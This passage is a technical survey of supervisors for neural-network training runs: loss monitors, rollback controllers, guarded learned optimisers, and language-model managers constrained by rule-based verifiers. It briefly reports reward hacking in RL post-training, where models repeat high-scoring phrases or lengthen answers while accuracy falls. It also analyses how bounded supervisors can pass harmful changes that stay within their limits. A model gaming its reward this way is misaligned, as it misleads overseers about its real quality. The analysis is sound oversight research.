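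But relying on the loop to alert an engineer wastes cluster time, because it occupies the whole cluster until someone looks, which could take hours overnight. A counter that paused the run and paged the engineer after, say, five resumes from one checkpoint would waste less time and still leave the decision to the same person. In terms of the limits discussed earlier, the K2 Team bounded how far back each automatic step goes, but not how often it happens or how much cluster time it uses in total.

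The published test also doesn't explain every stop. The K2 Team plots one attempt that stopped at step 199,543, three steps after the loss passed 9. The test needs ten high-loss steps, so it could not have triggered by then, and an engineer or some other mechanism must have stopped the run.

### Damage that the loss does not show

The monitor tracks only the training loss, and *K2-Horizon* includes cases where that was not enough. In a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15. The loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested and ended up higher than before the drop.

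If the drop had been permanent, only those tests would have revealed it. But a supervisor that rolled back because of the drop would have thrown away good training. The recovery also doesn't show whether the model was really worse at that checkpoint or whether something in the test, such as the format of the model's answers, had temporarily gone wrong.

Stagnation is another problem that causes no spike in the loss, so a threshold on jumps in the loss cannot catch it. The K2 Team planned to lower the learning rate smoothly to zero by the end of training for its previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025). Once the rate had dropped below 1 percent of its peak, the team noticed that the loss and the overall size of the weights had stopped changing usefully, so it changed the schedule to hold the rate at 1 percent of the peak.

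In reinforcement learning, even the main chart can mislead. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chart tracks the score, or *reward*, which is meant to rise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failures in which the reward rises while the answers get worse. A model may learn to repeat phrases that score well, or to write increasingly long answers without being correct more often. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a supervisor watching only the reward would have judged the run a success.

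Verma's remedy is to test the model regularly on separate questions with a separate measure of quality. This follows the old requirement that a monitor have its own sensor. Testing takes computing time, so engineers do it far less often than they record the loss, and damage can build up between tests.

### Can trouble be foreseen?

With enough warning, a supervisor could save an extra checkpoint or lower the learning rate before a spike instead of recovering after it. Three recent sources differ widely on how much warning there is.

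The K2 Team tested whether the flagship's gradient norm gave early warning of a spike. It modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. When the norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation above normal on a logarithmic scale, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times higher in phase 1 and 1.8 times higher in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team suspects that the rise in the last ten steps is part of the spike itself.

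Even as a warning, the signal would be weak because spikes are rare. In phase 1, a spike started at roughly one step in a thousand. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises that to about two in a thousand. If the same relationship held for a rise of three standard deviations, the chance would still be below 1 percent, so more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, report much better results on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. One warning rule used the *roughness* of the loss, which compares its step-to-step changes with its overall variation:

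$$\text{roughness} = \frac{\text{SD}(x_t - x_{t-1})}{\text{SD}(x_t)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the logarithm of the loss, and SD is the standard deviation over a recent window. Karlov and Kravatskiy chose the threshold on one set of runs and tested it on another. The rule flagged all 23 spikes within the 500 steps before they began, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. A more elaborate measure, which estimates how many independent quantities drive the loss, flagged 22. Simply tracking the lowest recent loss flagged all 23, with slightly fewer false alarms.

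Verma claims that most failed reinforcement-learning runs give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The most useful sign is the model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, which falls towards zero as the model settles on a single way of answering. But Verma reports a shorter lead in a series of failed runs with a model that answers questions by searching, where the number of searches per question shot up about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma gives no count of false alarms for either figure.

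These results may be compatible because they concern different events. Karlov and Kravatskiy counted a spike only if the loss rose at least tenfold, while the K2 Team's score can flag a rise of 20 percent. The collapse that Verma describes is a gradual change in behaviour, which leaves more time for warning signs to appear.

The two measurements also start from different points. The K2 Team measured back from the first abnormal step. Verma measured back from a visible break in the reward, and argues that the reward is the last chart to change. Part of the 30 to 100 steps is therefore the delay between the start of the failure and the break in the reward.

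The small transformers had an unusually regular task. With 30 percent of the possible sums as training data, a run went through the same 2,800 or so examples about 700 times. Its spikes are of a known type, which earlier researchers saw when the final layer's weights levelled off after growing rapidly. The flagship, by contrast, was trained mostly on new text. If an unlucky batch helps to set off a spike, earlier loss values can't show that the batch is coming.

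The searches also differed in scope, as the K2 Team tested one signal over the previous 100 steps, while Karlov and Kravatskiy compared many signals over the previous 500. Nobody has yet reported trying the roughness rule on a run the size of the flagship. K2-Horizon's public logs contain the loss at every step, so other researchers could test the rule without training a model.

If the false-alarm rate from the small transformers also applied to the flagship run, the rule would raise about 110 false alarms over 450,000 steps, compared with 40 actual rollbacks. That would be tolerable if each alarm only saved an extra checkpoint, but would waste a lot of compute if each one triggered a rollback. A warning ten steps ahead is useless to a monitor that reads the log every half hour. To act on it, a supervisor would have to check every step before the optimiser changes the weights.

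## What can a fixed-rule supervisor guarantee about an optimiser?

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) describes a supervisor that checks every update before it takes effect. The optimiser proposes new weights, and the supervisor tests them on a small, fixed set of held-out examples, called the probe set. The run keeps the new weights only if their loss on this set is close to recent values. The rule is simple enough to analyse completely, and Or proves a limit on how far the probe loss can rise. The limit holds for any optimiser, network or data, but a run can still fail slowly without exceeding it.

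### From proposal to decision

Let $y(w)$ be the average loss of the weights $w$ on the probe set, which has 16 examples. The controller keeps a reference $\hat y$, a moving average of the scores it has accepted. Before training, it saves the starting state and uses that state's probe loss as the reference. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser calculates an update as usual. This gives proposed weights $w'$ and a proposed optimiser state, since AdamW's running averages change too.
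2. The controller calculates the probe loss $y(w')$.
3. It accepts the proposal if $y(w') - \hat y_t \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed tolerance.
4. If it accepts, it saves a copy of the new weights and optimiser state. It also moves the reference a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new score: $\hat y_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t + \alpha\, y(w')$.
5. If it rejects, it restores the saved weights and optimiser state and leaves the reference unchanged.

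If the supervisor did not restore the optimiser state, the rejected gradient would stay in AdamW's averages and distort later updates. An exact copy may also need to include values that are neither weights nor optimiser state, such as the running averages of internal signals that ResNet-18, one of the networks tested, normally keeps.

The check takes little computing time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, scoring 16 examples adds about 4 percent to a step that trains on 128. Memory is a bigger problem for large models, because the controller needs a second copy of every weight and of the two averages AdamW keeps for each weight. For K2-Horizon's flagship, with 375 billion weights, the copy would take 4.5 terabytes at four bytes per number.

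Sixteen examples also cover very little. If images fall into ten equally common classes, one of which is ships, a random probe set has a 19 percent chance of containing no ships. An update could then ruin the network's ability to recognise ships with little effect on the score.

### A test with ten bad gradients

In the tests, Or trained two networks with AdamW for 250 steps. ResNet-18 sorted small photographs into ten classes, and a small Transformer predicted the next character in synthetic text. From step 120, the test multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Each experiment used 20 random seeds, and the controlled and uncontrolled runs had the same starting weights and batches.

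Without the controller, ResNet-18's probe loss jumped and recovered slowly, at speeds that varied widely between runs. The overall size of its weights grew and stayed large until the end. With the controller, the loss peaked lower and soon returned to its earlier level, and the weights stayed at their usual size. The Transformer's loss followed the same pattern. The probe score crossed the tolerance at step 120, the first step with an enlarged gradient.

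AdamW may account for much of the slow recovery, because it shrinks its updates after large gradients. With the usual settings, ten gradients at 300 times their normal size would leave AdamW's update divisor about 86 times too large at step 130 and still 60 times too large at step 250. If the gradients then returned to normal size, the uncontrolled run's weights would barely change for the rest of the test. The controller avoids this by restoring the optimiser state.

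Gradient clipping would have removed most of the enlargement before it reached AdamW. The experiments include no run with clipping, so they can't show how much the controller adds to clipping. Or also gives no values for $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$ and no count of false interventions, but reports that rejections were rare outside the ten bad steps. Even with no false interventions in the 4,800 normal steps of the ResNet-18 runs, the $3/n$ rule would support only a rate below one in 1,600. A run of 450,000 steps could then have about 280 false interventions, which would be tolerable because each one loses a single update.

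### How far the loss can drift

By the theorem, the probe loss after $t+1$ updates is at most $y_0 + (t+1)\varepsilon$, where $y_0$ is the starting loss. This holds because no accepted score can exceed the highest earlier score by more than $\varepsilon$.

A tighter bound follows from how the reference moves. An accepted score is at most $\hat y_t + \varepsilon$, so

$$\hat y_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t + \alpha(\hat y_t + \varepsilon) = \hat y_t + \alpha\varepsilon$$

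A rejected proposal doesn't change the reference. After $t$ steps, the reference is therefore at most $y_0 + \alpha\varepsilon t$, and the next accepted score is at most $\varepsilon$ above that:

$$y(w_{t+1}) \le y_0 + \varepsilon(1 + \alpha t)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, and a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens starts with a probe loss of 3.1. A model that guesses at random gives each token a probability of 1/32,000, so its loss is $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$.

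| Updates | Or's bound on the loss | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 53.1 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 103.1 | 8.2 |
| 1,440 | 147.1 | 10.4 |

The tighter bound grows 20 times more slowly, but it still allows the model to become useless after about 1,440 updates, or about 2,060 if the loss starts at zero. For ResNet-18, random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, which the bound allows the model to reach from zero within about 440 updates. The 250-step tests were too short for the loss to drift that far at this rate.

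The loss can rise steadily without failing any check. If the probe loss rises by 0.005 at every step, the moving average rises with it, and the gap between them approaches 0.1 without passing it. In general, if the loss rises by $r$ per step, the gap approaches $r/\alpha$, so the controller detects steady drift only if it is faster than $\alpha\varepsilon$ per step. With a larger $\alpha$, the average follows the loss more closely, so faster drift goes undetected.

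The moving average also weakens the check when training is going well. If the probe loss has been falling by 0.01 per step, the reference is about 0.19 above the latest score. An update could then raise the loss by 0.29, nearly three times the tolerance, and still pass.

This is the same weakness as in the drug-pump example, where a limit on each change did not limit the total. Designers could add a second rule that rejects any probe loss more than a fixed amount above the lowest so far. The loss could then never exceed that limit, but the controller would be more likely to get stuck.

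### A rollback of one update

The current state and the saved state are identical at the start of every step, although the algorithm stores them separately and Or describes the distinction as important. They begin equal, an acceptance copies the new state into the saved one, and a rejection copies the saved state back.

The controller keeps only one saved state, so a rollback can undo only the proposal it has just scored. If a harmful update passes, it overwrites that state. The K2-Horizon run got past a repeated loss spike only by resuming from an earlier checkpoint, which was further back than this controller can go.

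To save computing time, Or suggests scoring only every $q$ steps. This leaves the acceptance rule unchanged but changes the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the controller scores every update. With $q = 10$, nine updates out of ten take effect unchecked, and the loss can rise by any amount between checks. If the program also saves those unchecked states, the tenth check may restore one that is already damaged. To prevent this, the program would have to save only states that had passed a check, and a rollback could then discard up to ten updates.

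Less frequent scoring makes slow damage easier to detect, although sudden damage lasts longer. The reference can rise by at most $\alpha\varepsilon$ per check, so with the same settings the fastest drift that passes every check is ten times slower.

The controller can also get stuck, because it changes the reference loss only when it accepts a proposal. Suppose engineers replace the probe set to match a new mixture of training data, and the loss of the same weights rises from 0.88 to 1.10. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is still 0.98, so the controller would reject even an update that changed nothing, along with every proposal near it. A lasting fault that corrupts every gradient or a learning rate that has become too high could have the same effect. In the tests, the bad gradients stopped after ten steps, so the run could continue.

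The theorem still holds for a stuck run, because weights that never change can't raise the probe loss. It is purely a safety property and doesn't require the run to make progress. A counter could alert an engineer to a stuck run, as with K2-Horizon's repeated resumes.

### Proofs that include progress

Other methods come with proofs that the optimiser will eventually reach a good solution, but these proofs rely on assumptions that training a large network rarely satisfies.

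*Trust-region methods* build a simple model of the loss around the current weights and rely on it only within a certain radius. They choose a step that the model predicts will reduce the loss, then calculate

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual reduction}}{\text{predicted reduction}}$$

If the model predicts a reduction of 0.02 and the loss falls by 0.015, the ratio of actual to predicted reduction is 0.75, and the method would normally accept the step. If the loss rises, the method rejects the step and shrinks the radius, which tightens the limit on the size of the next proposal. This prevents the deadlock in Or's controller, where a rejection doesn't make the next proposal smaller. *A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (2026) proves that a step must succeed once the radius is small enough, if the loss estimates are accurate. *Stochastic Trust-Region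 Methods for Over-parameterized Models* (2026) proves that the number of rejected steps stays in proportion to the number of accepted ones. Among other conditions, it assumes that the random gradients are correct on average.

Faulty hardware can violate that assumption, and multiplying the gradients by 300 would too. These proofs then no longer apply, but Or's bound still does because it assumes nothing about the gradients. Accurate loss estimates also take a lot of computation. *ProxSTORM* (2025), whose applications include training a neural network, estimates the actual reduction in loss from random samples. If a step should reduce the loss by 0.001 and the sampling error is 0.01, the difference between the expected and estimated reductions is mostly noise.

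Other methods guard a *learned optimiser*, a neural network trained to propose weight updates. Learned optimisers can be fast on problems like those they trained on but fail badly on others, so researchers pair them with a conventional optimiser that has a convergence proof. This closely resembles the Simplex architecture, with the learned optimiser as the untrusted controller and the conventional one as the backup.

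Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, test a proposal by measuring how far the conventional optimiser would move from it. This distance, the *residual*, is zero at a solution. They accept the proposal only if its residual is below a fixed fraction, say 90 percent, of a reference value, and otherwise take a conventional step. In one version, the residual of each accepted proposal becomes the new reference.

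If the learned optimiser passes the test infinitely often, each pass cuts the reference by at least a tenth, so the residual approaches zero. Otherwise, it eventually stops passing, and every later step is a conventional one; those steps converge by themselves. This reference can only fall, whereas Or's can rise because the controller accepts scores above it. The proof requires a convex problem, which roughly means a loss shaped like a single bowl, and neural networks don't have such a loss.

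The guard in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) runs the learned and conventional optimisers for ten steps from the same weights, compares their losses on ten new batches, and keeps the better result. If the measured losses were exact, the result would never be worse than the conventional optimiser's from the same starting point, so the guarded optimiser would inherit the conventional one's guarantee. The paper's main proof also assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss.

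The guard worked well in most experiments. On images of handwritten digits, the learned optimiser was faster for about 1,000 steps and then diverged, and the guard switched to plain gradient descent. On larger image networks, the learned optimiser failed almost immediately, and the guarded run performed about as well as plain gradient descent. The guard by Heaton and colleagues diverged on those networks despite its proof, though different settings might have prevented this.

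The newer guard also failed once, on a simple two-dimensional problem where its loss began to diverge after about 20,000 steps. The two optimisers' results had become so similar that sampling error determined which one scored better, and the guard chose the diverging optimiser too often. Using more steps and batches per comparison fixed this, but also let each optimiser run longer between checks.

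Another reason to run ten steps per comparison is that a supervisor that judged every update separately could reject steps that lead to later progress. The learned optimiser's loss usually rises considerably before it falls, and Vítků and colleagues found that the optimiser needs this early stage to work. Heaton and colleagues also let the residual rise from time to time for this reason.

| Method | Condition for accepting a proposal | After a rejection | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
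|---|---|---|---|---|
| Or's controller | Probe loss at most $\varepsilon$ above a moving average | Restore the last accepted state | Limited rise in probe loss | Every update scored, exact restoration |
| Trust region | Large enough share of the predicted reduction | Shrink the radius | Progress towards a solution | Accurate estimates, gradients correct on average |
| Heaton and colleagues | Residual well below a falling reference | Take a conventional step | Approach to a solution | Convex problem |
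| Vítků and colleagues | Lower loss than the conventional result | Keep the conventional result | Convergence to the minimum | Smooth, bowl-shaped loss, exact comparison |

Designers also differ on when to trust the learned part again. Vítků and colleagues let it regain control whenever it wins a comparison. In *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024), the program switches permanently to the standard step size after one bad step. Some designs also include an emergency procedure that their proofs don't cover. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), the program uses a learned proposal only if it passes a check. If even the verified fallback fails, an optional procedure can continue from other saved candidates, but without the convergence guarantee.

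### Supervisors that change the settings

Some supervisors adjust the run instead of judging each update. *AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one, which looks for five problems: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, units stuck at zero, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. When it finds one, it restarts training with a fix from a built-in list, such as a different optimiser or a lower learning rate. If the same problem returns, it tries the next fix, and if the list runs out, it reports the failure with a full log.

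Across 495 small networks, AutoTrainer found 316 problems and fixed 309, with no false alarms. Average test accuracy on the affected networks rose from about 32 to 80 percent. The same settings did not always lead to the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained one network 100 times, many of its units got stuck at zero in 80 of the runs. Restarting training is practical for networks of this size, but not for a run that has already taken months.

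*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to choose a learning rate for each group of weights at every step of a training run. The network learns by reinforcement, mainly from how fast the training loss falls. It can only multiply the planned learning rate by a factor between about 0.27 and 3.7. Each factor applies to the planned rate, not the previous adjusted rate, so repeated changes can't build up. The sum of all the learning rates in a run is therefore at most about 3.7 times the planned sum. No similar bound limits the effect on the model being trained, which depends on how that model responds to the changes.

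Shang and colleagues tested whether this limit helps on a model with 130 million weights. They measured *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The planned schedule reached 24.50. A learned controller whose changes could accumulate did worse, at 27.09. Restricting the controller to adjusting the planned rate within fixed limits improved perplexity to 23.74, and using a separate rate for each group of weights improved it to 22.87. On a model with one billion weights, SOLAR improved perplexity from 16.48 to 14.87 and added 1.2 percent to the running time.

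SOLAR also has an emergency rule. If the training loss exceeds 1.5 times its moving average, the program stops the run and restores the latest of the safe checkpoints it saves every 1,000 updates. It restores the weights, the optimiser state, the random-number generators and the position in the data, but keeps what the learning-rate network has learned, because restoring that network too would probably lead to the same mistake.

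None of the main runs triggered the rule. It triggered when Shang and colleagues widened the permitted range of learning rates, and again in one of two runs where they removed part of the reward. Both runs finished after triggering it. In a separate test, they forced an eightfold jump in the learning rate and then restored the run, which matched the original loss curve almost exactly. This is good evidence that the restoration works, but a few recoveries give little indication of how often the rule would miss a failure.

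The threshold is also rather insensitive. A model with a perplexity of 23 would trigger it only when perplexity reached about 110. Early in training, while the average loss is above 6.9, even a return to random guessing wouldn't trigger it.

The rule can miss slow failures. In a stress test of the controller whose changes accumulate, the learning rate drifted to 5.7 times the planned rate, and the run ended with a perplexity of 79.58. The loss never spiked, and it may never have risen for long, since a model that learns too slowly can still improve throughout the run. Or's controller would probably have missed this failure too. To detect it, a supervisor would have to compare the run's progress with what engineers expected by that stage.

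### How a probe set wears out

Or's controller rightly gives the monitor its own data, a probe set that the optimiser never trains on. But the probe set becomes less independent as the controller bases decisions on it. The run keeps only updates that do well on the probe examples, so the resulting weights depend on them.

Suppose a program randomly guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions many times, and a supervisor keeps only the sets of guesses that get more than half right. Each set it keeps is slightly better than chance, by luck. If the program combines many of these sets by majority vote, their small advantages add up, and the combined answers score well above half on these questions but still only half on new ones.

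Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the error bounds for this problem. If someone chooses $k$ models in advance and scores them all on $n$ held-out examples, the largest error in the scores grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If each model can depend on earlier scores (*adaptive* reuse), the worst case grows like

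$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

and there is a known method that produces an error of this size. The figures below ignore constant factors and apply to accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Held-out examples | Checks | Chosen in advance | Adaptive, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 250 | 0.59 | No useful limit |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | No useful limit |
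| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The worst case assumes that someone uses every score as effectively as possible to fit the held-out set. Or's controller reveals much less, because the probe set affects the weights only through the pattern of acceptances and rejections. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that a short record of decisions can reveal little about the data behind them. If the controller accepts every update, only one record is possible, and the probe set is as good as an unused one. With up to ten rejections in 250 steps, there are about $2 \times 10^{17}$ possible records. Storing one takes 58 bits, compared with 250 for an arbitrary pattern.

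For a probe set of 10,000 examples, a standard bound then gives 95 percent confidence that the measured accuracy exceeds the true value by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for an unused set. With 16 examples, even an unused set could overstate accuracy by 31 points. The small size of Or's probe set is therefore a bigger problem than its reuse, at least while rejections are rare.

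Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, which slows the rate at which repeated use makes held-out data unreliable. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If they are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out, which is another limit on total effect.

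Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the worst case suggests. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks remained useful after years of reuse. Feldman and colleagues found that having many classes limits the damage, because it makes the right answers harder to work out from the scores. Their best attack on ImageNet overstated accuracy by only about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries.

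A supervisor that picks the best of several settings by probe score makes the probe set unreliable sooner than one that rarely rejects an update, because each choice can reveal more about the set than a single yes or no. Engineers can check for this by keeping another held-out set that no decision depends on. If the probe loss keeps improving while the loss on the untouched set does not, the probe set is no longer a fair test.

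## What changes when a language model adjusts the training run?

Fixed-rule supervisors respond only to problems their designers anticipated. Or's controller compares one number with a limit, and AutoTrainer checks for five named faults. A language model can read many signals at once, including combinations nobody has written a rule for, and choose among several settings. But nobody can analyse its judgement as completely as a fixed rule, so designers restrict how its answers can change the run.

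Rao and Advani (2026) describe a supervisor of this kind in *AI Training Manager*. The Manager is a tuning layer, because the optimiser still controls training and the Manager changes only the optimiser's settings. It cannot edit the weights, the network's structure or the training code.

### From measurements to a verified change

At regular intervals, the system goes through five stages:

1. The training program assembles the *telemetry*, a structured report on the run. It contains the current settings, recent losses and test results, and a record of the Manager's earlier decisions, with the expected and actual effects of each. Fixed text describes the task and lists the settings that the Manager may change.
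2. A reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, uses this report to decide whether to act. If it chooses a change, it also writes down the effect it expects and which measurements to check later. It can always choose to do nothing.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, turns the decision into a structured command. It receives no telemetry, and its instructions tell it not to reconsider the decision.
4. A *verifier*, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks the command. The command must have the right format, name only permitted settings, keep each value within a fixed range, and move it by no more than a step limit. Some actions are also eligible only in certain states of the run.
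5. The training program applies an approved command at the next suitable point, such as between two training steps.

If the command is invalid, the system asks once more for a correctly formatted answer. If that fails too, it does nothing.

Training continues while the models work, so an answer can arrive late. In the language-model experiment, the program discards any answer that takes more than 500 steps. Even a timely answer relies on older measurements, so the program checks whether the action is still eligible, though it doesn't recheck the diagnosis.

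A 500-step window suits problems that develop slowly. On a large run with ten-second steps, it lasts 83 minutes, far longer than many of K2-Horizon's loss spikes.

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the Manager could also roll back to an earlier checkpoint after a sustained decline. A rollback restores the weights and optimiser state but keeps the current settings, so it doesn't bring back settings that may have caused the decline. The Manager rolled back once in six runs.

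### Runs that were set up to fail

Rao and Advani tested the Manager on failures they created deliberately. In the first experiment, they trained a small language model on 2,000 short stories from the TinyStories collection, too few for 10,000 training steps. With fixed settings, the model memorised the stories. Its training loss fell to 0.118, while its loss on unseen stories (the *validation loss*) fell at first and then climbed to 1.971.

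The Manager could change the learning rate, two settings that discourage memorising, and the weight of a side task in which the model judged whether a story contained dialogue. It strengthened both anti-memorising settings and cut the weight of the side task, which the model had already learned, from 0.1 to as little as 0.004. The final validation loss was 0.900.

The second experiment used a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The *aggressive* settings combined large updates, a lot of random exploration and a weak penalty for collisions. The *conservative* settings were the opposite. The Manager had the same instructions and permitted settings in both cases.

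| Experiment | Measure | Faulty run | Faulty run with Manager | Healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 | 0.900 | 0.663 |
| Robot arm, aggressive | Share of attempts that reach the target safely | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.695 |
| Robot arm, conservative | Share of attempts that reach the target safely | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

Each figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The healthy TinyStories run used the same settings as the faulty one but ten times as many stories, which may explain why the Manager couldn't close the gap.

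The two robot failures needed opposite corrections. The Manager cut the main learning rate to less than a third of its starting value in the aggressive runs and raised it at least sevenfold in the conservative ones. It could also change the weights in the reward, such as the penalty for a collision. Changing these weights alters what the reward measures, so engineers can't compare the reward before and after. Rao and Advani therefore judged the arm by its rate of safe success, which the Manager could not redefine, on test episodes that the Manager never saw.

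The Manager often chose not to act:

| Experiment | Requests | Changes applied | Decisions to do nothing | Invalid answers | Late answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, three runs | 57 | 9 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot arm, six runs | 144 | 86 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

An audit program compared the predicted effect of each change with later measurements. In the robot experiments, 64 of the 86 predictions came fully true, 21 came partly true and one did not come true. On TinyStories, five of the nine came fully true, three came partly true and one did not. A prediction of improvement is likely to come true in a run that is already recovering, regardless of which change caused the recovery. Rao and Advani don't treat these figures as a measure of accuracy, because several predictions can depend on the same stretch of training.

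In one extra aggressive run, the telemetry did not include the record of earlier decisions. The Manager intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It kept reducing exploration and raising the collision penalty before the earlier changes could take effect. The arm reached the target safely in 65.6 percent of attempts, compared with an average of 76.4 percent with the record. A single run can't establish the size of this difference. MCAS on the 737 MAX also kept acting without taking account of its earlier activations.

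The experiments leave out several tests that matter for a safety layer. Every failure was deliberate and easy to recognise, and the networks were small. Rao and Advani expect a language model to be most useful in large runs with many objectives and signals, but they haven't tested it in one. They also didn't compare the Manager with a hand-written controller, which they expect to be simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when engineers know the fault and its remedy in advance. They acknowledge that early stopping, which keeps a checkpoint from before the validation loss rises, could have limited the TinyStories failure.

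They also did not attach the Manager to a healthy run, so the results don't show how often it would intervene when nothing is wrong. It chose to do nothing many times, which is encouraging, but all nine standard runs began with something wrong.

Finally, no experiment tested a faulty supervisor, either by giving the Manager false telemetry or by replacing GPT-5.4 with a model that made bad decisions. Only two of the 201 requests ended in an invalid answer, so the results mostly reflect the language model's judgement and give little evidence of how well the verifier would contain bad judgement.

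### What the verifier secures

A correct verifier guarantees that any applied command changes only listed settings, keeps them in range and respects the step limit, whatever the language models write. It doesn't check whether the diagnosis is right or the change will help. Rao and Advani say they do not intend these limits as a formal safety guarantee.

The verifier also doesn't compare the command with the decision behind it. If the reasoning model decided to halve the learning rate and the smaller model wrote a command to double it, the command would pass as long as doubling was within the limits.

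The paper on the Manager gives no numbers for its ranges or step limits, but an earlier system has a definite step limit. Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025), in *Interactive Training*, let OpenAI's o4-mini double the learning rate, halve it or leave it alone after every training step. If the rate starts at $\eta_0$, then after $n$ decisions it satisfies

$$\frac{\eta_0}{2^n} \le \eta_n \le 2^n\, \eta_0$$

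Ten allowed decisions can multiply or divide the learning rate by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The experiment started at 0.005, so ten doublings in a row would have raised the rate to 5.12 within ten steps.

The earlier one-weight network shows why a supervisor might keep doubling. The best $w$ is zero, and each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 2\eta$.

| Doublings so far | Learning rate | Each step multiplies $w$ by | Result |
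|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Slow progress |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Faster |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Fastest |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | Progress, with swings |
| 4 | 1.6 | −2.2 | The weight grows without limit |

The first two doublings speed up training, so a supervisor that judged by results would have good reason to double again. The run diverges two decisions later, although every command stayed within the step limit.

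The Manager has range limits, and a limit of 0.9 would have stopped the last doubling. But to choose a range that prevents divergence, designers must know where instability begins, and they usually don't know this for a real network.

The ranges also apply to each setting separately. In the robot experiments, the Manager changed at least seven settings, whose highest and lowest values alone form at least 128 combinations, and nobody has tested them all. Because the same limits served both faulty sets of settings, the permitted ranges presumably include most of the values in each set. If so, a mistaken Manager could move a healthy run close to the aggressive settings, under which the arm succeeded in 12 percent of attempts, without having any command rejected. To catch this, a safety layer would have to check the effect of a change, as Or's controller does, as well as the command.

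### A record of every request

Interactive Training puts a server between the training program and the person at a dashboard, or the other program, that adjusts the run. Either can use the server to change the learning rate, load a checkpoint, reset part of the network or replace the training data without stopping the run. The server logs every command so that someone can replay the interventions later.

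In the test with o4-mini, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the starting rate in their ordinary run. The fault was deliberate, as in the Manager's experiments. The agent lowered the rate, and the training recovered. A rule that halved the rate whenever the loss rose might have worked as well, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

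*Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which makes interventions easier to trace. The training code declares which settings and actions it offers. People, scripts and language models all send their requests to one queue, and the program applies them only at *control points*, places in the training loop chosen by its developers. Every accepted change is therefore complete before the next training step begins.

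A journal records each request in one sequence with the losses and checkpoints, including its source, time and content and whether it succeeded. An engineer who finds a damaged run can see which change came before the damage and who or what requested it. Only people may take destructive actions or change the agent's configuration.

If a request is outside a setting's range, version 2 *clamps* it, applying the nearest permitted value. The Training Manager would reject the same request. Suppose an agent means to request a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ but leaves out the exponent and requests 2. The paper's sample code permits rates from 0 to 0.01, so clamping would set the rate to 0.01, which is 500 times the intended value. Rejection would leave the current rate unchanged. ASTM's aircraft standard forbids its input manager from hiding an extreme command this way. The journal does still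 keep the original request.

Version 2 also pauses training while the language model replies, so the decision applies to the state it was based on, but the hardware sits idle in the meantime. If a reply takes 30 seconds and the program asks for one every 100 steps, a run with ten-second steps loses about 3 percent of its time. An outage at the model's provider could delay the run for longer, unless the designers add a time limit. The Training Manager avoids these delays by letting training continue, but it acts on older measurements as a result.

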